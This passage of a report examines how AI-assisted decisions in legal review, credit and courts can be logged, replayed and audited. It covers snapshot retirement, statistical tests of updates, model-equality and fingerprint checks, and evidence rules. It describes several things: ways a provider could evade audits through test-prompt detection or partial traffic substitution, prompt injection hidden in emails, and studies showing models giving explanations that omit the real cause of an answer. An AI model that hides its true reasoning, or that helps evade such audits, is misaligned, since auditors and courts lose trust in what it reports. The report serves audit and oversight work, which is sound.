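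The API can also change before the model is retired. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026, so a replay script that sends "temperature 0" will fail on that version. The firm would have to use an older version, so its archive should include the API version along with the model name.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Governments can end access to a hosted model without notice. On 12 June 2026, the US government applied export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners, to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order took effect immediately and barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

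The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after 19 days without access. The 60-day notice period did not help. A firm with a court deadline in those weeks could not have replayed a decision made with either model, however carefully it had recorded the settings. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce", which suggests that customers should not assume the interruption was a one-off.

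Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, reported that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would now go to Claude Opus 4.8. A company that had validated Fable 5 for such work before 12 June would have had to test it again, even though its name had not changed.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in its client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on the nationality of their AI tools' users. If similar but narrower restrictions returned, one member of a review team might be able to rerun a decision while a foreign colleague could not.

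If a firm runs a small model on its own computers, no vendor could switch it off overnight. The government could still restrict how the firm uses the model.

### What an update does to a validated system

Suppose the law firm validated its assistant on 500 emails whose status senior lawyers had already settled. The vendor then announces a replacement for the snapshot, and the firm runs the new version on the same 500 emails.

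| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 432 | 18 |
| Old version wrong | 12 | 38 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 88.8%, a loss of 1.2 percentage points. To find out whether this could be chance, a statistician would use McNemar's test, which looks only at the emails where the two versions differ. If the new version were neither better nor worse, each of these emails would be equally likely to go either way. With $b$ decisions changing from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the test statistic is

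$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(18-12)^2}{18+12} = 1.2$$

The usual threshold for significance is 3.84, so the fall is not significant. To reach that threshold, the split would have had to be at least 21 to 9.

There are only two possible labels, so the new version decided 30 of the 500 emails differently, or 6%. In a review of 500,000 documents, that would be about 30,000 changed decisions. The near balance of gains and losses will not matter to an opponent who holds one of those documents.

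The test also doesn't show that accuracy held up. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 0.9. The firm would need about 3,300 emails instead of 500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true loss of 1.2 points, with 6% of decisions changing.

Some of the 30 changes may have nothing to do with the update. If the old version changes 2% of its decisions between two ordinary runs, about 10 of the 500 would have changed anyway. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average flip rate of about 8% with no update, so for a system that varied this much, 6% would not be evidence of any change. The firm needs to run the old version twice, before the vendor retires it, to find its normal flip rate. This step is unnecessary with a deterministic classifier, because every changed decision comes from the update.

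Lawyers should then read the 30 emails. If the 18 new errors are spread across many kinds of document, the firm may decide to accept them. If 15 of them involve an outside consultant, the new version probably handles emails involving consultants differently, and the firm can correct the model's instructions or send those emails to a person.

How the firm scores the answers can matter as much as the model. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, is the best-known early study of changes in hosted models, and although it is now mainly of historical interest, it illustrates this problem. The paper's first version asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they tested numbers that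 weren't prime, they found that the March model had called almost every number prime and the June model almost none. Neither model was good at the task, and only the default answer had changed.

The study also reported a sharp fall in the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code, which the scoring counted as failure. The criticism is fair about ability, but a company that fed the output straight into another program would have had a broken system even if the code inside the marks was perfect. The firm should therefore test the whole process, including the rule that turns a reply into a decision, and use a test set with enough emails of both kinds.

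### Approving changes in advance

An organisation can allow a system to change without accepting every update the vendor sends. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical devices called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the agency published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

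A manufacturer of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, for example, might expect to retrain its model as it collects scans from new types of machine. It submits a plan with its application to sell the device. The plan has three parts. A description of modifications lists exactly what may change. A modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and inform users. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. It can't use the plan to give the device a different purpose or to release an update that fails its tests.

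Under the change control in the draft Annex 22, a manufacturer decides after each change whether to test again. In an FDA plan, the manufacturer instead sets the tests and pass marks before it knows how the new version performs, so it can't relax them to suit the result.

The law firm could write a similar plan for moving from one snapshot to the next. The plan might require that the confidence interval rule out a loss of more than 2 points, that a lawyer read every changed decision, and that the old version stay in use until both steps are complete. The update in the example would fail because its interval extends to a loss of 3.3 points. It would have passed under a rule that rejected only statistically significant losses. A firm can even benefit from testing fewer emails under such a rule, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference.

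The FDA's procedure assumes that the manufacturer decides when to update. An API customer with a pinned snapshot has roughly that control, although the retirement date limits how long it can wait. Sixty days is enough to run 500 emails through two versions, but it leaves little time if the new version fails and the firm has to find another model. A copilot customer can't follow such a plan, because the vendor may replace the old version before the customer has tested the new one. The customer can only look for changes after they happen, with daily test documents or the more formal tests that auditors use to detect a swapped model.

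### What pinning costs

A firm that stays on an old version also keeps its faults. For example, an email can contain hidden text that instructs the assistant to classify it as harmless, an attack called prompt injection. If a newer snapshot resists such instructions better, the firm remains exposed, and attackers have had longer to study the old version. An old model also lacks information about recent law. A model from May 2025 can't have learned about *Heppner*, the 2026 ruling on strategy papers made with an AI tool, so the firm would have to add the case to its instructions and test that change.

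Customers of hosted models receive fixes to the serving code automatically, as those who had pinned Claude Sonnet 4 did in September 2025. This is convenient, but it is possible only because the vendor can change that code without asking them.

A firm that runs its own model has to install software fixes itself, and delaying a fix to the server software can be dangerous. In 2025, for example, vLLM's developers fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code on some servers. A firm that refused every update to preserve exact replays would have left that flaw open on a computer holding confidential emails. But updating the server software may also change a few close decisions.

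The firm can deal with this by keeping two copies. It installs security updates on the working copy, reruns its test set after each one, and records the result. It keeps the old copy, with the original software, on an offline machine and uses it only for replays. This costs little for a compact classifier, which runs on an ordinary computer. For a large language model, it could mean keeping several expensive GPUs idle for years in case someone challenges a decision.

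## What an auditor can verify

The offline copy that the law firm keeps for replays helps in a dispute only if someone outside the firm can check it. That person might be a regulator's examiner, an auditor working for the client, or the other side's expert, whose access depends on the court. The table's rows from the third down apply only if the auditor also has the full logs.

| Access | What the auditor can establish about a past decision | What the auditor must take on trust |
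|---|---|---|
| Saved outputs only | What answer someone saved, and whether it fits the document | That the answer is genuine, and everything about the system behind it |
| Full logs | The recorded prompt, retrieved text, settings, model name and human decision | That the log is complete and unaltered, and that the named model really answered |
| API queries | Whether the service now behaves like a trusted copy of the model, or like its own earlier answers | That the service handled the original request the same way |
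| Weights | Whether the file matches a hash from the time, and whether the logged answer is plausible for that model | That this file produced the answer, with the logged settings |
| Weights and serving software | Whether the logged input gives the logged output, and which edits would have changed it | That the logged input was the real one |

### Checking a small classifier

A compact classifier is the easiest system to audit because the firm can give the auditor the whole model. The auditor can then check the file's identity with a cryptographic hash, a checksum that also resists deliberate forgery. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code, and there is no publicly known way to build a second file with the same code as the first.

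In May 2025 the firm hashes a file containing the weights, the threshold and the text-splitting program, and sends the hash to someone outside the firm, such as the client. In November 2026 the auditor hashes the file the firm hands over and compares the two hashes. The auditor then runs the file on the purchasing manager's email and compares the result with the logged score of 0.57. If the hashes and scores match, the firm had this exact file in May 2025, and the file produces a score of 0.57 for this email.

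The date of the hash matters as much as the hash. If the firm first discloses it in November 2026, it shows only that nobody has changed the file since then. The firm could have trained a more convenient model between the decision and the disclosure. Replaying other decisions makes such a switch harder to hide. If the auditor picks 299 logged decisions at random and all of them match, the same calculation as for repeated runs shows, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of the logged scores differ from what the file produces.

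A match doesn't show that 0.57 was the right score or that the model treats different groups fairly. The auditor can investigate both in a separate test by running the same file on emails whose correct status senior lawyers have settled.

A match also doesn't show that the logged email is the one the manager sent. Suppose the original lacked the phrase asking for advice, and the classifier scored it 0.38, below the threshold. If someone later adds the phrase to the stored copy and changes the logged score to 0.57, the replay will still match. The auditor therefore needs a copy from outside the firm's control, which in this case is the one the outside consultant received.

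Finally, the reviewer may have ignored the score. Only the record of the human decision, or the reviewer, can settle that.

The same check works for a small language model, although the file is much larger and a fair replay requires the software and hardware listed in the replay checklist. If the replay runs on a different type of GPU, a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, since such a change altered 4.6% of the labels from Suzuki's repeatable system.

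### Why a log is not a replay

A log contains what software or staff recorded when the decision was made, while a replay is a new experiment on the same system. A replay can therefore reveal errors in the log that rereading it can't. For example, if the log lists a temperature of zero but the service ignored that setting, a replay at temperature zero may give a different answer. A log also can't show what the system would have done if the consultant had not been copied.

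But a log can outlive the model, as it would have if the firm had used `o4-mini`.

The firm can at least prove that nobody rewrote the log afterwards. Each evening it hashes the day's entries together with the previous evening's hash:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\|\, \text{log}_n)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and the bars mean joining the two pieces of text. If someone alters an entry from 12 May, the hash for that day changes, and so does every later one. The firm therefore only needs to send an outsider an occasional hash to protect all the entries before it. The hashes don't reveal whether an entry was false from the start.

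### Why a written explanation is not evidence of how a model decided

A copilot's log often includes an explanation generated by the model for its verdict. An auditor can use the log to verify that the model generated this text, but not that the text describes how the model reached the verdict. Even an exact replay only produces the same text again.

In 2023, Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Samuel Bowman tested the explanations language models give for their answers. They showed the models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A), then asked a new question. The models became more likely to choose (A), even when it was wrong, and their explanations were plausible but almost never mentioned the pattern. Reasoning models do somewhat better. In 2025, Anthropic planted hints in questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned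 the hint about 25% of the time. Both experiments used models that are now old, and the rates for current ones may differ, but an auditor may still be unable to tell from an explanation whether it leaves out the real cause.

An auditor who can run the model can test a stated reason as with the classifier, by editing the email and rerunning the model. Suppose the copilot wrote that the email was privileged because the manager asked for advice. If the verdict hardly ever changes when the auditor removes that request, the request was not necessary for the verdict. It may still have contributed, because the lawyer's name among the recipients could have been enough to produce the same verdict without it.

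The explanation can still be useful as an argument. A senior lawyer can compare it with the email and decide whether it justifies withholding the document, regardless of what produced the model's verdict.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require logs for "high-risk" systems, which include tools that assess people's creditworthiness and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. For AI in products, the Commission may limit some duties, including logging, where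 product law already protects people equally well.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include events relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a credit model, the article doesn't expressly require logs to include the model version, the full input or the random seed, and it doesn't require anyone to be able to run a decision again.

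Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The system's provider also has a six-month minimum, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. A log from May 2025 deleted after six months would have been gone for a year by the time of the challenge. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control, so the user of a hosted system may have little to keep.

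The law firm's tool would probably fall outside these rules even if the case were in Europe, because it helps one party sort its own emails. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* describes the relevant category as tools that assist judicial authorities or alternative dispute resolution.

The act's rules on access may help auditors more. A company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must have a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access it needs to comply. The EU's AI Office can also order the companies it supervises to give it access to their systems and to preserve data. A regulator may therefore be able to verify items in the lower rows of the table that a customer can't.

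### Testing a hosted model from outside

Most customers of a hosted model can only send it questions. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test for that situation. The test compares the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model the service claims to run.

The auditor takes 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from the service and ten from the trusted copy, at the same temperature. That makes 250 answers from each source. Gao and colleagues used short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the models had to continue for up to 50 tokens. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the service runs the right model, its answers should resemble the trusted answers as closely as the trusted answers resemble one another. The test statistic, called the maximum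 mean discrepancy, measures how far this fails:

$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{\text{trusted, trusted}} + \bar{k}_{\text{service, service}} - 2\,\bar{k}_{\text{trusted, service}}$$

Each $\bar{k}$ is the average number of matching positions between answers from the two sources named. Suppose the trusted copy answers "Yes it is" and "Yes it may", and the service answers "No it is" and "No it may". The two trusted answers match in 2 positions, and so do the two from the service. Pairs with one answer from each source match in 1.5 positions on average. The statistic is 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5), or 1.

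To see whether 1 is unusually large, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates the statistic. Four answers can be split into two pairs in only three ways, and two of those give a statistic of 1, so 1 is not unusually large. With 500 answers there are far more possible splits, and the auditor can try 1,000 of them. If fewer than 5% give a statistic as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ. Gao and colleagues mostly drew fresh answers from the trusted copy instead of shuffling, but found the same trends when they shuffled.

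The simulations used models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, altered either by quantisation, which saves money by storing the weights in fewer bits, or by a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text. With ten answers per prompt, the test detected the change in a median of 77.4% of trials, but it was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always detected a completely different model, except for some swaps within Meta's Llama family, which it detected about three times in four.

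The team then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in summer 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang had co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose services all passed. The team disclosed this in the paper and said it had shared nothing with any provider before publication.

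A service that fails the test isn't necessarily worse at its job. On programming problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services. A single failure also isn't conclusive, because an auditor who tests an honest service every month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. For the real services, Gao and colleagues used a 1% level and counted a service as failing only if it failed at least half of ten repeats.

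A customer of OpenAI or Anthropic has no trusted copy of their closed models to compare the service with, but an auditor can compare its current answers with earlier ones. If the law firm ran 25 test emails ten times each during the review and kept the answers, the auditor could repeat the test in November 2026 to find out whether the service had changed, provided the vendor still offered the model. A customer who buys access through a reseller can compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests resellers this way on 16 models, including versions of GPT and Claude, and estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to a cheaper model. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) is about auditing how much reasoning a service does, which OpenAI once reduced by mistake for 25 days.

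### How a provider could pass the test anyway

The test assumes that the service treats the auditor like any other customer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines what a dishonest provider could do. The simplest trick is to recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. An auditor can make this harder by using prompts that look like ordinary work, such as emails from the review.

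A provider could also send only some of the traffic to a cheaper model. In the experiments by Cai and colleagues, the test did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed copy. The statistic is a squared distance, so replacing a share $\lambda$ of the answers shrinks it to $\lambda^2$ of its value when all are replaced, or 4% at a 20% share. The auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to compensate. That would still cost only a few dollars at 2024 prices, when the Wikipedia test cost at most 14 cents, but so many repeated questions may reveal the auditor to the provider.

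The two papers report different results for how well the test works, even without such tricks. Cai and colleagues found that it detected the change less than 20% of the time when they compressed smaller models to 8 bits. An auditor should therefore first compress a copy of the model being audited and measure how often the test detects the change.

Other text-only approaches did worse. Programs trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, according to earlier research that the paper cites, but they scored about 50% at telling a model from its compressed version, which is no better than guessing. When asked what they were, models gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA" often changed the name they gave.

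Requiring an exact match produces false alarms. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services with greedy decoding and ran the same models on their own machines. The outputs never matched exactly, probably because of differences in rounding and software, so an auditor who required identical text would have flagged every provider.

Token probabilities are much more informative than text because even mild compression shifts them. But few providers disclose many of them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned the 20 highest probabilities for each token and Anthropic returned none.

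### Checking saved answers against the weights

An auditor who has the weights can test the saved answers directly, which is much closer to checking a past decision. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this that requires the random seed but tolerates rounding differences, so the auditor doesn't need the original hardware.

The auditor feeds the prompt and the whole saved answer into the model at once, much as LLM-42 does when it checks its own text. For each position, the program computes the raw scores, adds the noise that the seed produces and finds the token with the highest total. It then measures how far the saved token falls short of that total:

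$$\delta = \max_i\,(z_i + T g_i) - (z_{\text{saved}} + T g_{\text{saved}})$$

In the earlier example of seeded sampling, the totals were 12.21 for "privileged" and 13.03 for "not". If the saved answer has "not" at that point, the gap is zero. If it has "privileged", the gap is 0.82, which is far more than rounding usually causes, whereas a gap of 0.01 would be unremarkable.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. When the service was honest, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly on average, even across different hardware. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with gaps from trusted runs. This method distinguished weights compressed to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting a subtler change, to the precision of the stored results that the model reuses during generation, took 1,000 to 5,000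 tokens. For the largest model, a mixture-of-experts model, honest runs varied so much across different GPUs that the standard version of the method could not detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

The method is better at checking a whole review than a single decision. Even when a service has been slightly altered, over 95% of tokens often still match. If tokens differ independently, a 20-token reply matches completely about 67% of the time when the per-token match rate is 98%, and 36% of the time when it is 95%, so one reply is weak evidence either way. But 250 such replies give the auditor 5,000 tokens to compare, and the firm's review produced hundreds of thousands of replies. The auditor can establish that the stated model generated the batch, then check the gap for the token that gave the verdict on the disputed email.

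Without the seed, the auditor can measure how probable each saved token was, but detecting some changes, such as compression, takes about five to ten times as much text. A provider can also easily fool this check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average looks right. In the tests, this reduced detection almost to chance.

In other methods, the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with each answer. *TOPLOC* (2025) needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 2 gigabytes for 500,000 replies of 500 tokens each. *TOPLOC* reports detecting every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms, although Karvonen and colleagues say its single threshold misses small changes such as compression. Their own fingerprint detected 4-bit compression from two tokens. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC to check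 training text generated on computers the project did not control. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and the project could check just a random sample because nobody knew in advance which answers it would pick.

A fingerprint shows that the model would produce these internal numbers when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. This matters in a dispute because someone could write a convenient reply by hand, run it through the genuine model and save a matching fingerprint. The seed-based check would probably expose the forgery, since the seed would rarely select the same words.

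### Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

These checks require the weights, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not release for their main models. A zero-knowledge proof would let a vendor show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the weights. The vendor publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a hash does, and later supplies a proof that anyone can check.

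Such proofs are still very slow. A 2025 system cited by Karvonen and colleagues takes about 44 minutes (2,646 seconds) to prove a single token from Llama-2-7B. At that rate, a 200-token reply would take about six days. Another system, from 2024, needed 986 seconds of preparation and 803 seconds of proving for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving has become faster since 2022, when a proof for one prediction by a small image classifier took 41 minutes, according to Gao and colleagues. But leading hosted models are probably far larger than any of these models.

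Proving time is less of an obstacle for disputed decisions than for everyday use. A vendor could wait until someone challenges the verdict on an email and then prove only that verdict. If the verdict were one token from a 7-billion-parameter model, a 44-minute proof would be acceptable in litigation. The vendor would still need to have published the commitment before the review and kept the weights since.

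Attested hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator can't read or change what is inside. When the server starts, the hardware hashes the software and weights inside and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 GPU with and without this protection. It reduced the server's output by 2.9% with 64 requests at once, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, and by about 15% with a single request.

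If the law firm had received a signed hash with each reply in May 2025, an auditor could still verify it in November 2026, even after the vendor had retired the model. The auditor could confirm that the same weights and software produced the replies on every day of the review, which no outside test of a closed model can establish after the fact. The auditor could not rerun the model on the email, and would have to trust the hardware manufacturer and assume that its protections hold against a vendor with physical access to the machine. All of this depends on the vendor offering the service, using software that outsiders can inspect, and publishing the hashes.

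## What an opposing expert can test in court

An opposing expert usually has less access than an auditor. The other side doesn't want to help, the judge decides what it must hand over, and the expert's time costs money. But the judge can exclude evidence that nobody can check.

### Matter of Weber

Michael Weber left a house in the Bahamas to a trust for his son Owen, with his sister Susan as trustee. Owen argued that she should have sold it years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated the loss and cross-checked the figures with Microsoft Copilot. The case came before Judge Jonathan Schopf of a New York court that handles wills and trusts.

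According to Schopf (2024), the expert in *Matter of Weber*, Ranson, could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it had used or explain how it worked. The judge therefore could not rerun his query and wrote a new one, asking what $250,000 invested in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth at the end of January 2021. Copilot gave $949,070.97 on one court computer, $948,209.63 on another and a little over $951,000 on a third.

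The highest and lowest answers differ by about $2,800, or 0.3%, and imply average annual returns of 8.66% and 8.64%. Schopf accepted that the differences were not large, but wrote that any variation "calls into question the reliability and accuracy of Copilot" as a source of evidence.

All three figures could be wrong. The correct one comes from multiplying the starting sum by the fund's return, $r_t$, in each of the 193 months:

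$$V = 250{,}000 \times \prod_{t=1}^{193} (1 + r_t)$$

An expert who does this calculation in a spreadsheet gets one answer, and an opponent can check every monthly return against the fund's records. Copilot may have found different returns each time or rounded them differently, but an opponent can't tell which from three totals without workings.

The missing record mattered at least as much as the variation in the answers. If Ranson had kept the prompt, the reply and the sources, the trustee's lawyers could have checked his figure without rerunning anything. Even if the court's computers had produced three identical answers, that would not have helped him, because the answers would not have shown what he had asked.

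Ranson's testimony failed on other grounds too. He cited an outdated version of the investment law and did not know the difference between two standard ways of calculating damages. His damages report left out the $485,000 the trust received when it sold the house in 2022, and started the calculation in 2004, although the trust did not own the house until 2008. At the average growth rate implied by Copilot's figures, three extra years inflate the result by about 28%, nearly a hundred times the spread between the three answers. Owen had not proved that the trustee breached any duty, so Ranson's damages figure did not affect the outcome.

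Schopf still ruled that lawyers in later cases must disclose that they are offering AI-generated evidence, and that the court should hold a hearing before admitting it on whether experts in the field generally accept the method. The ruling's definition of AI covers any program that uses machine learning to simulate human intelligence, so a fixed classifier could need a hearing as well. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

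Schopf contrasted Copilot with TrueAllele, the DNA software that New York's highest court accepted in *People v. Wakefield* in 2022. Experts had explained TrueAllele's mathematics at a full hearing and pointed to peer-reviewed studies. Its results also vary slightly between runs, so variation alone does not make a program's output inadmissible in New York. Experts can explain where TrueAllele's variation comes from and measure it, but Ranson could do neither for Copilot.

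The law professor Eric Goldman thought the case needed no special rule for AI because experts already have a duty to "show their work" (*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on his blog). An expert who uses a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and one who uses a chatbot should hand over the queries for the same reason. Goldman also called it "a bit of a parlor trick" for the judge to ask Copilot whether it was reliable.

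The ordinary duty would have been enough to reveal that Ranson's prompt was missing. But a query is harder to check than a spreadsheet, because it contains only the question and not the calculation. An expert who uses a copilot can hand over everything they typed, and the other side may still be unable to reproduce the answer.

### The test for expert evidence

Federal courts apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side that offers a qualified expert must show that each of these is more likely than not:

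- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury.
- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judges to use in assessing reliability, including whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, its known error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Under New York's *Frye* standard, which Schopf applied, admissibility depends mainly on acceptance in the field.

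Repeatability can help a party meet Rule 702, although the rule does not mention determinism. If the loan applicant who was refused with a score of 0.21 sues, the lender's expert might testify that the model predicts defaults well and that it gave her that score. A validation study supports the first claim, but the expert needs a good record to show that the lender used the right version, entered her income correctly and recorded the score accurately. The opposing expert can check that record by replaying the application.

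The purchasing manager's email would be handled differently because a judge decides whether a document is privileged. Rule 104 exempts that decision from most rules of evidence, so the judge can read the email in private. If it asks for legal advice in confidence, it doesn't matter whether the software scored it 0.57 or 0.17.

The software matters more when the opponent attacks the whole review, for example by arguing that the firm wrongly withheld thousands of documents. It also matters if the firm hands over a privileged email by mistake and wants it back. Under Rule 502, the firm keeps the privilege if it took reasonable steps to prevent the disclosure and acted promptly to correct it. Test results from before the review are good evidence of reasonable steps, even if the system can't repeat its answers.

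### Draft Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies, but a party can also try to offer a program's output without an expert. A technician who knows only how to run a face-recognition program might tell a jury that it matched the defendant. Cross-examining the technician would reveal nothing about how often the program is wrong.

The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a Rule 707 to close this gap. The version in Furman (2026), *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, would apply Rule 702's four requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony. The party would have to give notice before relying on the output and would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced it, although the judge could accept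 other proof in exceptional circumstances. The rule would not cover facts that courts already accept without proof, such as distances from Google Maps.

A note attached to the draft lists what judges should consider. The table applies its questions to the two kinds of system.

| Question in the draft note | Pinned classifier | Hosted copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the training data represent the people in the case? | The owner can check if it kept the data | The customer usually can't check |
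| Has anyone validated the system in similar circumstances? | A test of the archived version still applies | A test applies only to the version tested |
| What records does the system keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the output? | An expert can do both with the file, software and inputs | An expert can audit a complete log but usually can't reproduce the output |
| Have independent evaluators tested it, and does the opponent have access? | The owner can provide a copy | The opponent can buy access to the current service, which may differ |
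| Does the opponent know how and why it works? | Yes for a simple model, much less for a large network | Only what the vendor discloses |

A copilot does badly on most of these questions, but the draft would not automatically exclude its output. Under the note, a judge should usually find the method unproven if nobody can explain how the system reached its result. A party can overcome this by having an expert explain how the developer trained the system and by showing that its error rate is low, for instance through validation studies. Reproducibility is only one of several considerations, so the draft is closer to the position that favours validation than to the one that would allow only fixed models. A copilot's customer might still struggle to make this case, because vendors say little about how they train their models.

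The committee disagreed from the start about whether the rule was needed. The Justice Department cast the only vote against publishing it for comment in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. Furman said at the time, "We don't know whether this should be ultimately approved."

The committee had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Three supported the draft without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many commenters objected that the draft's original term, "machine-generated" evidence, was too broad, and the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence". Some wanted to require an expert in every case. One proposal, in testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) for a January hearing, was to write new standards for machines instead of making each reader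 translate rules about human experts. The committee's adviser replied that the same tool would then be held to different standards depending on whether an expert relied on it.

At the May meeting, the Justice Department's representative said that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could handle it under existing rules if they did. A federal public defender replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence, and gave the example of software that extracts data from phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but software that searches them for patterns and infers who knows whom does the work of an analyst.

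The committee recommended no action in May and put the draft on the agenda for its autumn meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was more than three years from taking effect. This fits the committee's timetable, under which a rule published in summer 2026 could take effect in December 2028, and one published a year later could take effect in December 2029.

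The committee met in Boston on 15 October, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*, which collects official notices. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, from LCJ, which lobbies for civil defendants, says the purpose of the October symposium is to decide whether Rule 707 and a companion rule on deepfakes are needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and the difficulty of defining AI. The committee that supervises all the federal rules next meets on 5 January 2027.

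According to the official record, the committee revised the draft proposal after the public comments and kept studying it. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin goes further than that record when he writes that the proposal "did not survive its public comment period", in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which limits what witnesses may repeat from other people, to cover what an AI system told them. Furman's committee had considered hearsay a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the original speaker.

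Bellin and the committee agree that an expert who relies on an AI tool must already show that it is reliable. Whether Rule 707 is adopted therefore makes little difference in a case like *Weber*, where an expert used the tool.

Other countries are working on similar rules. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted provisions on AI-generated evidence and expected to have the text in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026). A British report on using AI to prepare court documents makes recommendations about expert evidence, according to *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings* (Carolino, 2026).

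### Access to secret software

A system can give its owner perfectly repeatable answers that no one else can check. Teachers in Houston faced this problem with EVAAS, a statistical program that rated them by how much their students' test scores had grown compared with the state average. The school district used the ratings in dismissal decisions. SAS, which made the program, treated its software as a trade secret.

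In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much greater access to the code. To correct an error in one teacher's data, the district would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which could alter other teachers' scores.

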